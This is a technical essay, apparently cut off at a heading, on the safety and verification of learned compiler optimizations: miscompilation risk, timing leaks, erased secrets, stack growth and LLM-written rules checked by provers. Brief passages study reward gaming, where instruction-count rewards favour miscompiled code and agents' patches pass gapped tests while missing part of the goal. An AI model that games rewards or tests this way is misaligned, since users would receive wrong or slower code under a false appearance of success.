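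In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a sample of miscompilation bugs in Clang and LLVM, which random testing had found and developers had since fixed, affected real software. They used 309 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with more than ten million lines of C and C++ in total. Almost half of the bugs changed the machine code of at least one package, though usually only a tiny part of it. The test suites of all the affected packages produced two failures. Bugs that users had reported or that formal verification had uncovered did no more damage and caused one failure.

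This is reassuring for people who compile ordinary software with a standard pipeline. Package tests can miss wrong results, but if these bugs had done serious harm, more than two failures should have turned up. The finding is weaker evidence about unusual pass sequences, because Debian is affected only by bugs that a standard pipeline can trigger.

### Sequences that nobody has run before

Testing with standard pipelines misses much of LLVM. In *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025) ran GrayC, a leading tool for generating C test programs, for four hours with LLVM at `-O3`. The generated programs never exercised 47.5 percent of the optimization passes and reached only about 12 percent of the lines in the part of LLVM that contains the passes.

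Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for testing optimizations individually, and both apply to phase ordering. First, one pass can remove the opportunities for another. For example, unrolling a loop early can leave nothing for the pass that would have made the loop process several numbers at once. Second, the standard pipelines leave out some passes, in some cases because the developers don't consider them mature. Testing individually exercised all 37 optimizations in their study, while testing through the pipeline missed 12. A policy that can pick any pass can also pick those 12.

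Other researchers search for bugs by varying the optimizations as well as the test programs. *Boosting Compiler Testing via Compiler Optimization Exploration* predicts which combinations of settings are most likely to trigger a bug and tests those. It found 17 previously unknown bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed or fixed 11 of them. *CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) explores optimization sequences systematically and found 14 previously unknown bugs in the latest versions of both compilers, 13 of which have been confirmed or fixed. It also found many more bugs that depend on particular sequences than earlier methods did, so ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs.

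A learned policy that can run any pass in any order therefore probably raises the risk of miscompilation. The 2021 experiments used 45-step episodes with 42 passes to choose from at each step, which allows 42⁴⁵, or about 10⁷³, sequences, far too many to test more than a tiny fraction. There seems to be no published measurement of how often learned sequences miscompile real programs compared with `-O2` or `-Oz`.

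The reward could make matters worse than the number of sequences suggests. If a faulty pass deletes code that the program needs, the instruction count falls and the reward goes up. Suppose that one sequence in 1,000 miscompiles a certain program and that the broken version is always smaller than any correct one. Someone who picks a sequence at random has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a broken program. Someone who tries 1,000 random sequences and keeps the smallest result has a chance of

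1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

because a single broken version among the 1,000 is enough to win. Not every miscompilation shrinks a program, so the real effect should be weaker. But the selection works in the wrong direction, and training a policy on instruction counts applies the same pressure over many thousands of episodes.

Developers can test a fixed policy like any other compiler release, as MLGO's developers do. They can compile a large collection of programs with it, run the programs' own tests and look for differences. `-O2` has never been proved correct either, and people rely on it because it has passed this kind of test for years. If the pass sequences the policy chooses most often trigger a bug, the tests have a fair chance of finding it, and the developers can then repair the pass or remove it from the policy's options.

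This reply works well for MLGO, where the passes run in their usual order, but it is weaker for a policy that composes a new sequence for each program. Every program compiled with `-O2` tests the same pipeline again. A learned ordering may produce a sequence for the next user's program that has never been run before, so a clean test record is weaker evidence about how that compilation will go.

Developers could restore most of the value of testing by having the policy pick one of, say, 50 complete sequences instead of assembling its own. Testing 50 pipelines is a lot of work but possible, and each user's program would again test a pipeline that many others share. Programs that need an unusual order would lose some performance. Developers could also exclude passes that LLVM's developers consider immature, and give the policy no reward when a compiled program fails a differential test.

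People who tune a single program are in a better position because they can test the result itself. If a search finds a faster version of a video encoder, the encoder's developers can run their full test suite on that version before releasing it, and keep the pass list fixed until the next release. The test suite has to catch anything the search has broken, so it should include inputs that the search did not use to measure speed.

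## What semantics preservation does not protect

If every pass is correct and the model can choose only among legal options, the compiled program refines its source whatever the model chooses. Bad choices can still cause harm, because refinement covers only observable behaviour, and only in programs whose behaviour the language defines.

### Faulty programs

Refinement does not restrict what a program does after it reaches undefined behaviour. In CompCert, this follows from the simulation proofs. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) explains that once the original program reaches undefined behaviour, it is stuck and takes no further step, so the new program has no step to match.

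An inlining decision can therefore change what a faulty program does. This C code tries to detect overflow after it has happened:

```c
static int bytes(int n) { return n * 1000; }

int reserve(int n) {
  if (n <= 0) return -1;
  if (bytes(n) < 0) return -1;   /* did it overflow? */
  return bytes(n);
}
```

If `n` is 3,000,000, the product doesn't fit into 32 bits, and an ordinary processor wraps it around to −1,294,967,296. If the compiler leaves the calls alone and has no other information about `bytes`, the second test catches the negative number and `reserve` returns −1. If the compiler inlines the calls, it can determine that the code multiplies a positive number by 1,000. It may assume that the multiplication doesn't overflow, so it can delete the test, and `reserve` then returns −1,294,967,296. Both versions refine the source, and a yes-or-no decision about whether inlining is profitable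 determines which one the user gets.

*Interface Compliance of Inline Assembly* (2021) documents a similar effect. C programs can contain fragments of assembly code, and the programmer has to tell the compiler which registers and memory each fragment changes. A fragment with an incomplete declaration may work for years inside its own function, because the rules for function calls happen to protect the caller's values. Inlining removes that protection. In small test programs designed to provoke the problem, inlining broke four of six patterns of faulty declaration. Inline assembly is an extension of C, so this is not undefined behaviour in the standard's sense, but here too the compiler relies on an assumption that the program violates.

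It is hard to say how often such faults matter in practice. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) examined 429 small C programs taken from 35,711 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, and classified 280 as security bugs that the compiler had introduced. In 25 of these, the compiler had turned undefined behaviour in the source into a broader security problem. The other 255 include ordinary miscompilations, and the sample was not random, so these numbers do not measure how often a correct compiler causes harm.

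A language can close this gap for a particular operation by defining its behavior. With the GCC and Clang option `-fwrapv`, signed overflow wraps, so every legal version of `reserve` has to return −1 for 3,000,000. The results of Popescu and Lopes suggest that this slows programs only a little. Handling memory errors would slow them more, because a program would have to check its memory accesses as it runs.

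Returning to the hand-written heuristic would only hide the fault. A program that has always worked with one set of inlining decisions will probably work again if it gets the same ones. This helps a company with a lot of old code, but the next compiler release may change the hand-written heuristic's decisions too.

### Secrets left in memory

Even a program without undefined behaviour can lose a security protection. D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, define the gap in their title as what arises when an optimization preserves a program's functionality but violates a security guarantee in its source code. They assume that the optimization is sound and correctly implemented, so they are not describing compiler bugs. Their best-known example looks roughly like this:

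```c
void login(void) {
  char pwd[64];
  read_password(pwd);
  check_password(pwd);
  memset(pwd, 0, sizeof pwd);   /* erase the password */
}
```

Nothing reads `pwd` after the last line, so the erasure has no effect on the program's output. Compilers treat this as a dead store and delete it. The password then stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a memory error elsewhere in the program.

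The policy can affect whether the compiler removes an erasure. If the erasure is in a separate helper function that the compiler hasn't analysed, the compiler has to keep the call, but once it inlines the helper, it can identify the store as dead and remove it. Inlining can also make secrets last longer. D'Silva and colleagues point out that inlining a function like `login` into its caller puts the password in the caller's stack frame, the memory that holds a function's local variables, where it may stay for as long as the caller runs. A phase-ordering policy trained to lower the instruction count is even rewarded for removing erasures, because each removal lowers the count.

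D'Silva and colleagues trace the gap to the machine model used in correctness proofs. In the C standard's model, local variables cease to exist when their function returns, but on a real computer their bytes are still in memory. They describe a proof as a game in which a security analyst picks an execution of the compiled program, and the compiler writer has to find an execution of the source that looks the same to an observer. For dead-store elimination, the compiler writer can always win if the observer sees only arguments and return values, but the analyst wins if the observer can also see leftover memory. The proof method works in both cases, so a stronger guarantee needs a more detailed machine model but not a new kind of proof.

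However, security can be much harder to check than correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that checking whether a compiler removed dead stores correctly takes polynomial time, but whether the removal introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, the leak problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They therefore propose a cautious version of the optimization that runs in polynomial time and is proved secure, but may keep some stores it could safely have removed. They also show that security follows from correctness for several other transformations. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) extends translation validation to security properties, so that a checker can confirm them without trusting the compiler.

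Another approach is to make the erasure part of the behavior that ordinary refinement preserves. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) inserts an artificial read of the buffer after the `memset` and passes the result to an operation that counts as input or output. This makes the erasure's effect observable, so the compiler has to keep it, but someone has to mark every secret. According to Xu, Lu and colleagues in *Silent Bugs Matter*, compiler developers expect users to understand all the assumptions in the language specification, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Turning off optimization would avoid this dispute, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown for that kind of approach. Returning to the old heuristic would not help either, since standard compilers delete such erasures without any machine learning.

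### Timing leaks

Attackers can also learn secrets by measuring how long a program takes or which parts of the processor's cache it uses. Cryptographic libraries defend against this with constant-time programming. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) defines this requirement through a leakage trace, which lists every memory address that a program reads or writes and the outcome of every branch. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same leakage trace, whatever the secret inputs are. Despite the name, the requirement is not about measured time.

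Suppose a program has to choose between `x` and `y` depending on a secret bit. An `if` statement would put the bit into the trace, so programmers use arithmetic:

```c
uint32_t pick(uint32_t x, uint32_t y, uint32_t bit) {
  uint32_t mask = -bit;            /* all zeros or all ones */
  return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
}
```

A compiler may recognize this pattern as a choice between two values and turn it back into a branch. The function still returns the same number, so the compiler has preserved its semantics.

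In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in practice. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM, ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys, and compared the traces. Of 5,716 compiled binaries, 429 contained at least one secret-dependent branch, and 368 contained at least one secret-dependent memory access. The compilers had introduced leaks into five of the eight libraries, including HACL\*, whose source code is formally proven to be free of them. The study did not test whether attackers could exploit each leak, and its method can miss leaks.

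Small changes to the source can affect whether a compiler introduces a leak. None of the compilers in the study introduced a leak into one widely used routine. But when Schneider and colleagues made harmless changes to similar code, such as moving the mask arithmetic into its own function, the compilers did introduce leaks. Results also differ between studies. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* found evidence supporting BearSSL's constant-time claims, while Schneider and colleagues found leaks in BearSSL and four other libraries.

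Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced individual leaks to the passes that caused them. In BearSSL's code for RSA encryption, a loop reads a whole table and uses masks to keep only the entry it needs, so that the addresses don't reveal which entry that is. LLVM 18 undoes this protection as follows:

1. It inlines the small function that compares the loop counter with the secret index.
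2. It replaces the mask arithmetic with `select`, an IR instruction that picks one of two values. The code is still constant-time if the back end turns `select` into a conditional move, which makes the choice without a branch.
3. It applies loop unswitching, which moves the choice out of the inner loop and turns it into a branch. The program now skips the inner loop for every entry except the secret one.

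Decisions about profitability can determine whether an RSA key leaks. LLVM unswitches a loop only if a heuristic rates this as profitable. Turning off unswitching was not enough, because loop vectorization then introduced a branch. When vectorization was also turned off, the back end converted a conditional move into a branch, again because a heuristic rated this as profitable.

It would be hard to train a policy to avoid timing leaks by rewarding it for code size or speed, because neither measure shows whether the code leaks. In BearSSL's code for digital signatures, unrolling the inner loop led LLVM to restore the constant-time arithmetic, as long as loop unswitching was off. When Geimer and Maurice disabled unrolling too, the leak came back. Unrolling protected this code, but an optimization that protects one piece of code may expose another.

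A hard limit on which transformations the compiler may apply works better than returning to hand-written heuristics, which caused these leaks. Geimer and Maurice disabled conditional-move conversion, loop vectorization and loop unswitching, the last by setting its threshold so that the compiler never considers it profitable. This removed every leak that LLVM had added to constant-time code in their tests. The average slowdown was 3.3 percent for BearSSL and 0.7 percent for MbedTLS, another library, and neither was statistically significant. For GCC, a different set of three flags caused a similarly small slowdown. However, they found the responsible passes largely by hand, so they may have missed some.

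### Compilers that preserve constant time

The theorem about confined heuristics also holds for a stronger relation. Let t ⊑ᶜᵗ s mean that t refines s and that t is constant-time whenever s is. Like ordinary refinement, this relation is reflexive and transitive, so the same induction applies. If t ⊑ᶜᵗ s for every t in L(s), then no policy can add a timing leak to a constant-time program. This requirement makes the legal set smaller. For example, loop unswitching would be legal only if the condition it turns into a branch is not secret. The compiler would need to know which values are secret or treat every value it is unsure about as secret.

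In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved such a result for a modified version of CompCert. The original compiler sometimes added branches of its own. For instance, x86 had no instruction for converting an unsigned 32-bit integer to a floating-point number, so CompCert branched on whether the integer was large. Barthe and colleagues replaced such branches with conditional moves, then proved that each of 17 passes, including inlining and register allocation, preserves the constant-time property. In their view, a compiler's correctness should not depend on its heuristics, and a learned inlining heuristic in this compiler should not be able to add timing leaks.

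The additional proofs took about half a person-year and made the formal development 14 percent larger. The compiled programs were on average only 1.45 percent slower than with the original CompCert. The modified compiler doesn't support `switch` statements or functions that take or return whole structures. Two passes, one that moves local variables out of memory and one that removes unused global variables, have no complete constant-time proof. The theorem covers only programs without undefined behaviour, so a single memory error can void the timing guarantee.

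Conoly and colleagues deal with a complication that Barthe and colleagues left out. Languages leave some choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put a temporary buffer, so even two runs with the same inputs may have different traces. For a program that receives a public username u and a secret passphrase p, their basic requirement is

there is a function f such that, for every u and p, the leakage trace is f(u)

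The function f must be chosen before the passphrase, because if each passphrase could have its own f, f could simply return the passphrase. The requirement can be extended to programs in which the compiler makes some of the choices, provided secrets do not influence those choices. A compiler from Bedrock2, a small C-like language, to RISC-V machine code has been proved to meet this condition.

*SECOMP* (2024) notes that Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography, also has a compiler proved to preserve constant time. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof for a small compiler based on Jasmin's. This proof also covers speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them.

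Mainstream compilers have no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (August 2025) describes a proposed function, `__builtin_ct_select`, that programmers can use instead of mask arithmetic. LLVM would keep it through all its passes as a special instruction that none of them may turn into a branch. This protects only the choices that programmers mark. In a May 2026 test run recorded in LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), 88,045 tests passed and one, a test of the new function itself, failed.

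### Stack space, size and compile time

Refinement as CompCert defines it also ignores how much memory a program needs. In the following code, inlining can make a working program crash:

```c
static void report(int id) {
  char msg[4096];
  /* write a message into msg and print it */
}

int count(struct node *t) {
  if (!t) return 0;
  if (t->damaged) report(t->id);
  return 1 + count(t->left) + count(t->right);
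}
```

Without inlining, `msg` takes up stack memory only while `report` runs. If the compiler inlines `report`, every active call of `count` may reserve 4,096 bytes, even if no node is damaged. A stack of 8 megabytes, a common default on Linux, then has room for fewer than 2,048 nested calls, compared with about 131,000 without inlining if each call otherwise needs 64 bytes. An inliner trained to reduce code size may well make this choice, because `report` has only one call site and the compiler can delete the original afterwards.

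A stronger preservation relation can cover this case. Shyamsunder mentions extensions of verified compilers that guarantee bounds on stack space or memory. A hard limit takes less work, but it has to measure stack memory. MLGO's growth limit counts IR instructions and would not catch the 4,096 bytes, so an inliner needs a separate stack limit for recursive functions.

Limits on code growth also don't prevent a policy from inlining too little, which could make programs slow. If the aim is small code, the compiler could build each module with both the learned policy and the old heuristic and keep the smaller result. This would guarantee that no module is larger than under the old heuristic, but would roughly double compile time. If the aim is speed, choosing the better result requires running the program on realistic inputs, which an ordinary build cannot do.

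### A proved bound for one inliner

Shyamsunder's work in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) shows what a proof about the quality of decisions can look like. One part resembles CompCert's inlining theorem and proves that inlining any candidate call site preserves semantics. The other part concerns the procedure that picks the call sites.

The model considers only delays in the instruction cache, which holds code in blocks called lines. Each call site can be inlined or preserved, and each option uses certain lines. If x call sites use line r, each of them suffers a delay of

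cᵣ(x) = aᵣx + bᵣ

on that line. This is an affine function, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero. A call site's delay is the sum over the lines it uses, and the program's cost C is the sum over all call sites. The procedure lets one call site at a time switch to its other option if this strictly reduces its own delay, and it stops when no call site can improve.

If two call sites call the same function and the compiler keeps both calls, they both use the line that holds the callee, where the delay is x + 3. If the compiler inlines both calls, the two copies end up on another line, where the delay is 3x.

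| Decision | Delay of first site | Delay of second site | Cost C | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve both | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Inline the first only | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Inline both | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

From the first row, the first site switches because its delay falls from 5 to 3. The second site does not switch, because switching would raise its delay from 4 to 6.

With many call sites, one might worry that they would keep undoing each other's improvements forever. The potential Φ in the last column rules this out. It adds up, for every line r, the delays for one user, two users, and so on up to the current number xᵣ:

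Φ = Σᵣ (cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(xᵣ))

When a call site leaves a line, Φ loses exactly the delay that the site had there, and when it joins a line, Φ gains exactly its new delay. Each switch therefore changes Φ by the same amount as the site's own delay, which in the example is −2. Since the delays are whole numbers, every switch lowers Φ by at least 1. With N call sites, E lines, and no aᵣ above A or bᵣ above B, Φ starts at no more than

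E(A·N(N + 1)/2 + BN) ≤ E(AN² + BN)

so the procedure stops after at most E(AN² + BN) switches. In the example this bound is 36, although one switch was enough. The cost is never more than 2Φ, so after k switches it is at most 2(E(AN² + BN) − k). A compiler could therefore stop after a fixed number of switches at its faster settings and still have a guarantee, though a weak one.

The bound of 2.5 times the optimum comes from research on congestion games, in which players compete for shared resources. Let xᵣ be the number of call sites that use line r when the procedure stops, and yᵣ the number in the best possible solution. No site can gain by switching to its option in the best solution, where it would share each line with at most xᵣ others. This gives

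C ≤ Σᵣ yᵣ(aᵣ(xᵣ + 1) + bᵣ)

For non-negative integers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The right-hand side is therefore at most (5/3)C\* + (1/3)C, where C\* is the lowest possible cost. Subtracting (1/3)C from both sides and multiplying by 3/2 gives C ≤ 2.5 C\*.

These results come from a model that covers only leaf calls, where the callee contains no further candidates for inlining, so it excludes the chains of calls that make inlining grow out of control. It also leaves out the main benefit of inlining, that later passes can simplify the copied code. The optimum in the bound is the best solution in this model, which may not be the fastest program on a real processor.

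Most importantly, the bounds hold for this procedure, not for an arbitrary learned policy. In the example, a policy that inlines both calls has a cost of 12 instead of 7, and with steeper delays the ratio could be arbitrarily large. A compiler could run Shyamsunder's procedure starting from the learned policy's decisions, since the bounds hold from any starting point. But the procedure would also undo good decisions whose benefits the cache model doesn't include.

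### Inputs that mislead a learned policy

A policy may perform well on most programs and still make bad decisions after a small change to its input. Consider a function with a test that never succeeds:

```c
static unsigned twice(unsigned n) {
  if (n * (n + 1) % 2) pad();   /* n or n + 1 is even */
  return 2 * n;
}
```

If the compiler doesn't detect that the test always fails, the function has three basic blocks instead of one, and two of them follow a conditional branch. MLGO's inliner takes both counts as inputs, so the extra line could change whether the function is inlined, even though it doesn't change what the function computes.

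In a neighbouring field, Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025) studied 20 learned models that analyse compiled programs, for instance to detect malware, find vulnerabilities or recognize similar code. Their paper, *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, describes a search for compiler options that make unmodified LLVM inline far more than usual, up to 79.64 percent of functions in one experiment. The extra inlining preserves the program's behaviour but changes its instructions and control flow. Models that relied on such features were often highly sensitive to the change, and an attacker could use it to evade detection.

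Those models analyse finished programs, so the study is only indirect evidence about models inside a compiler. But MLGO's inliner also relies on counts of blocks and calls, which can change while the program's meaning stays the same. In CompilerGym, code grew tenfold on randomly generated programs, which shows that a learned compiler policy can fail badly on unfamiliar input even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The study of finished programs also suggests that security tools trained on the old heuristic's output may become less accurate under learned inlining, because the new policy changes what compiled programs look like even though they all still work.

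A misleading input can make a confined heuristic choose badly, but only among legal options. An attacker who writes the source code gains little from this alone, since writing slow code directly is easier. The risk is greater if the attacker can steer the compiler towards a known bug in a pass or a timing leak in someone else's code. A correct pass would rule out the miscompilation, and a stronger preservation relation would rule out the timing leak, but neither would make the heuristic's decisions more stable.

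Hard limits can cap the resulting growth or compile time. The compiler could also fall back on the hand-written heuristic when a program's measurements are far outside the range of the training data. This would lose some performance on unusual programs that the model would have handled well, and it would not be triggered by an input like `twice`, whose measurements are ordinary. Such changes can also affect the hand-written heuristic, as when the extra newline slowed down Linux.

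## Models that write code instead of choosing transformations

A confined heuristic can choose only from the options its compiler offers. In free-form code generation, a model writes the new code itself, so it isn't limited to those options, but its mistakes can end up in the compiled program.

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, trained a single language model both to choose transformations and to write the optimized code. Given an unoptimized function in LLVM's IR, the model wrote a list of passes, the instruction counts before and after running them, and the code they should produce. On 100,000 functions that were not in its training data, the model's code compiled 90.3 percent of the time and matched the compiler's output character for character 68.4 percent of the time. Most of the code that failed to compile had type errors. In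 one case, the model had dropped a single character from a 493-character string.

The other 21.9 percent compiled but differed from the compiler's version. Cummins and colleagues could not say how much of it was wrong, because different code can do the same thing. At least one output was certainly wrong. The original function returns the lowest eight bits of a fixed 64-bit number, which equal −91 as a signed integer. The model replaced the calculation with a constant, as the compiler does, but used the wrong value.

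Another example from Cummins and colleagues shows how hard such code is to judge by eye. A loop counts `i` upwards until `i * i` exceeds `y`, and then the function returns 2 in any case. The model deleted the loop. This seems to be legal, although they call it unsafe because the loop never ends if `y` is the largest possible integer. The loop can only run forever if `i * i` overflows, which is undefined behaviour here.

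None of these errors affected the pass list. Cummins and colleagues gave only the list to the compiler, which ran its own passes on the original function. Writing code was a useful training exercise for the model, since the gain over `-Oz` fell from 4.95 to 4.15 percent when they left it out. In the main test, the model's lists produced 3.0 percent fewer instructions than `-Oz` without any trial compilations.

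These error rates are out of date. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) extended the task to LLVM 17 and to random lists of up to 50 passes, with either IR or assembly as the output. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 570 optimized versions of C and C++ programs. All compiled, and only one failed the checks that followed. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but code that doesn't compile is now a smaller problem than code that compiles, passes the tests and is still wrong.

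### Four designs for one small function

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, describe this function from a report of an optimization that LLVM missed:

```
define i1 @f(i8 %x) {
  %s = lshr i8 4, %x
  %t = trunc i8 %s to i1
  ret i1 %t
}
```

The code shifts the number 4 right by `x` binary places and returns the lowest bit of the result. In binary, 4 is 100, so that bit is 1 only if `x` is 2. A single comparison of `x` with 2 could replace both instructions.

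A model that chooses passes can run `instcombine`, which replaces short patterns of instructions with simpler ones. But `instcombine` left the function unchanged until LLVM's developers added a rule for this pattern in September 2025, and presumably no other pass would have helped before then.

A model that proposes rewrites can write the comparison itself, and a prover then checks the new function against the old one. If the model mistakenly tests whether the second-lowest bit of `x` is 1, the prover will find an input that exposes the error, such as 3, for which the old function returns 0 and the new one returns 1.

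A model can also write the missing rule for `instcombine`. The compiler will then improve this pattern in every program, but a mistake in the rule can break every program that contains the pattern.

Finally, a model can rewrite the function with only tests to check the result. If the tests use 0, 1, 2 and 4 as inputs, the wrong version above passes. Here a tester could try all 256 inputs, but a function with two 64-bit inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

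| Design | What people have to trust | If the model errs | Improvements within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a pass | Every pass on the list | The program is slower or larger | Those that existing passes can make |
| Propose a rewrite to a prover | The prover, its description of the IR, and the code that connects it to the compiler | The prover rejects the rewrite | Any rewrite that the prover can prove |
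| Write a rule or heuristic for the compiler | The new code, on every program it will ever process | A bad rule can miscompile many programs; a bad heuristic should only make them slower or larger | Any pattern that recurs across programs |
| Write new code, checked by tests | The model, on every input that the tests leave out | The error reaches users if the tests miss it | Any, including a different algorithm |

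### What a prover can establish

The translation validator Alive2 works on one function at a time. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how refinement treats poison, LLVM's marker for a meaningless result. If the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value but must not trigger undefined behaviour. If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

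The rule works in only one direction. Shifting an 8-bit number by eight or more places gives poison, so for `x` = 9 the old function returns poison and the comparison that replaces it returns 0, which the rule allows. Replacing the comparison with the shift would be illegal, because the program would get poison where it used to get 0.

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, let Alive2 decide whether to accept a language model's rewrites. They chose lazification, which delays the calculation of a function's argument until the function needs it. For example:

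```c
int pick(int use, int v) { return use ? v : 0; }

int run(int use, int n) { return pick(use, slow(n)); }
```

C computes `slow(n)` before it calls `pick`, even if `use` is 0. After lazification, `run` instead passes a thunk, which holds the code and data for computing `slow(n)`. `pick` runs the thunk only if it needs the value, and stores the result for reuse. Lazification saves time if `use` is usually 0 and wastes time if it is usually 1.

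Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer, supplied the training examples, which were 2,307 functions from eight C libraries, 615 of them lazified. Alive2 checked each rewrite the trained model proposed. If the check failed, the model received the error report and tried again. Only 19 programs failed at first, 17 of them because of syntax errors alone, and all 19 passed after two to nine rounds.

Singh and colleagues observed no violations of semantics on LLVM's test suite, but performance was much worse than with Wyvern. Only 9.8 percent of the benchmarks ran as fast or faster, about 76 percent had fewer lazified functions and ran slower, and the average running time rose from 0.110 to 0.218 seconds.

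They attribute the model's caution to the verification, but the training examples are a more likely cause, because Wyvern had left almost three quarters of them unchanged. Verification seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the model received no feedback from Alive2 during training and few programs failed the check afterwards. If the examples are the cause, better training could make the model faster without weakening the check.

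### When caller and callee both change

Lazification is hard to check by comparing one function with another, because it changes `run` and `pick` together. The old `pick` takes a number and the new one takes a thunk, so they share no input on which to compare them. The two versions of `run` take the same inputs but call different functions. A checker cannot tell whether they return the same result without looking inside the functions they call.

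One solution is to inline `pick` into both versions of `run` before comparing them. This would work here, but it becomes impractical with recursion or long chains of calls. Another is to prove separately that the new `pick`, given a thunk that produces v, behaves like the old `pick` given v, and that `run` always builds such a thunk.

Either way, the proof depends on what `slow` does. If `slow` prints a message, lazification removes the message whenever `use` is 0. If `slow` reads a variable that `pick` changes before it runs the thunk, the result may differ. If `slow` never finishes for some `n`, the old program hangs where the new one returns 0. A checker therefore has to establish that the delayed calculation has no side effects, doesn't depend on anything that changes in the meantime, and always finishes.

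Singh and colleagues don't explain how they presented such pairs to Alive2. Their result is encouraging evidence about the programs they tested, but it doesn't show that Alive2 proved each whole program correct.

Alive2 has other limits, even within a single function. It unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss an error that first appears in a later iteration. It checks a transformation only for particular integer sizes, and it may run out of time on complicated arithmetic.

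Liao and colleagues address these limits with Trivet, in which a language model writes the proof and Lean, a proof assistant, checks it. In a test on 74 valid and 74 invalid LLVM transformations, Trivet proved all the valid ones correct and refuted all but one of the invalid ones. Alive2 could confirm only 20 of the 30 valid transformations that had fixed integer sizes and no loops. Trivet's proofs can cover all integer sizes at once and, for a restricted class of loops, any number of iterations.

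The model in Trivet can write almost any proof, but it can't change what it has to prove. Trivet rejects a proof that alters the theorem or either function, adds its own axioms, or contains the placeholder that marks an unfinished step in Lean. As with an untrusted allocator in CompCert, a bad proof wastes time but should not get an incorrect transformation accepted. People still have to trust Lean's small proof checker and the description of LLVM's IR that the proofs use.

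### Writing rules for every program

Checking a rule can be cheaper than checking rewrites one by one, because a single proof covers every use of the rule. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, start from single examples such as this one, where ⊕ is exclusive or and & is bitwise and:

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 = (x & 94) ⊕ 53

Since & distributes over ⊕, the left-hand side equals (x & 94) ⊕ (173 & 94) ⊕ 57. The two constants at the end combine to 12 ⊕ 57 = 53. The same steps work for any constants, which gives the general rule

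((x ⊕ C₁) & C₂) ⊕ C₃ = (x & C₂) ⊕ C₄, where C₄ = (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃

The LPG system has a language model propose such generalizations, then checks them for correctness with a verifier and for speed with a cost model. It succeeded on 90 of 102 examples, including 74 of the 81 that involve only integers. Hydra, an earlier tool that searches for rules without a language model, succeeded on 35 of those 81.

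Someone still has to implement a proved rule in `instcombine`, which has more than 50,000 lines of C++ code. Xu and colleagues tested whether coding agents can do this. They gave four models three attempts at each of 19 tasks, which were based on 21 real reports of missed optimizations. They compared the results with the patches that LLVM's developers had accepted. They checked the patches on 18,673 variations of LLVM's own tests, using Alive2 for correctness and a processor model for speed.

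For the function above, the developers' rule covers shifts of any power of two and of numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all ones. One agent's rule missed the second kind of number and one type of shift. None of the twelve attempts at this task passed LLVM's own tests, and only two produced neither wrong nor slower code on any of the variations. The developers' patch can also make code slower, when the program also uses the shifted number elsewhere.

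A rule that is too narrow is safe, but some of the agents' rules were wrong. GPT 5.4 mini produced incorrect transformations in 7 of the 19 tasks, GPT 5.4 in 5 and Gemini 3 Flash in 4. Sonnet 4.6 and the developers' patches produced none. Accepting the agents' patches without further checks would therefore have added bugs to the compiler. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

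Tests alone are a weak safeguard here. In one task, the compiler had to simplify "v < 0.01 or v < 1.99" to "v < 1.99". Sonnet 4.6's patches passed LLVM's tests in all three attempts, but the tests didn't include a program that also used the result of the second comparison elsewhere. In that case, a patch could add a duplicate comparison instead of reusing the existing one. The duplicate would only slow the program, and there is no sign that the model was trying to cheat. But when tests have a gap like this, a patch can be rewarded for passing them even if it misses part of the goal. In two other tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed the tests in two of three attempts, but all of its patches produced wrong or slower code, or failed outright, on some of the variations.

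LLVM's tests can also reject an improvement, because they compare the output with expected text. One agent's patch simplified the sum of eight copies of a single bit to 0, which is correct because a one-bit sum keeps only the remainder after division by two. The patch failed because the expected text contained a longer calculation. Xu and colleagues then submitted a change that makes LLVM produce the better version, and LLVM's developers accepted it.

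### Heuristics that a model writes as source code

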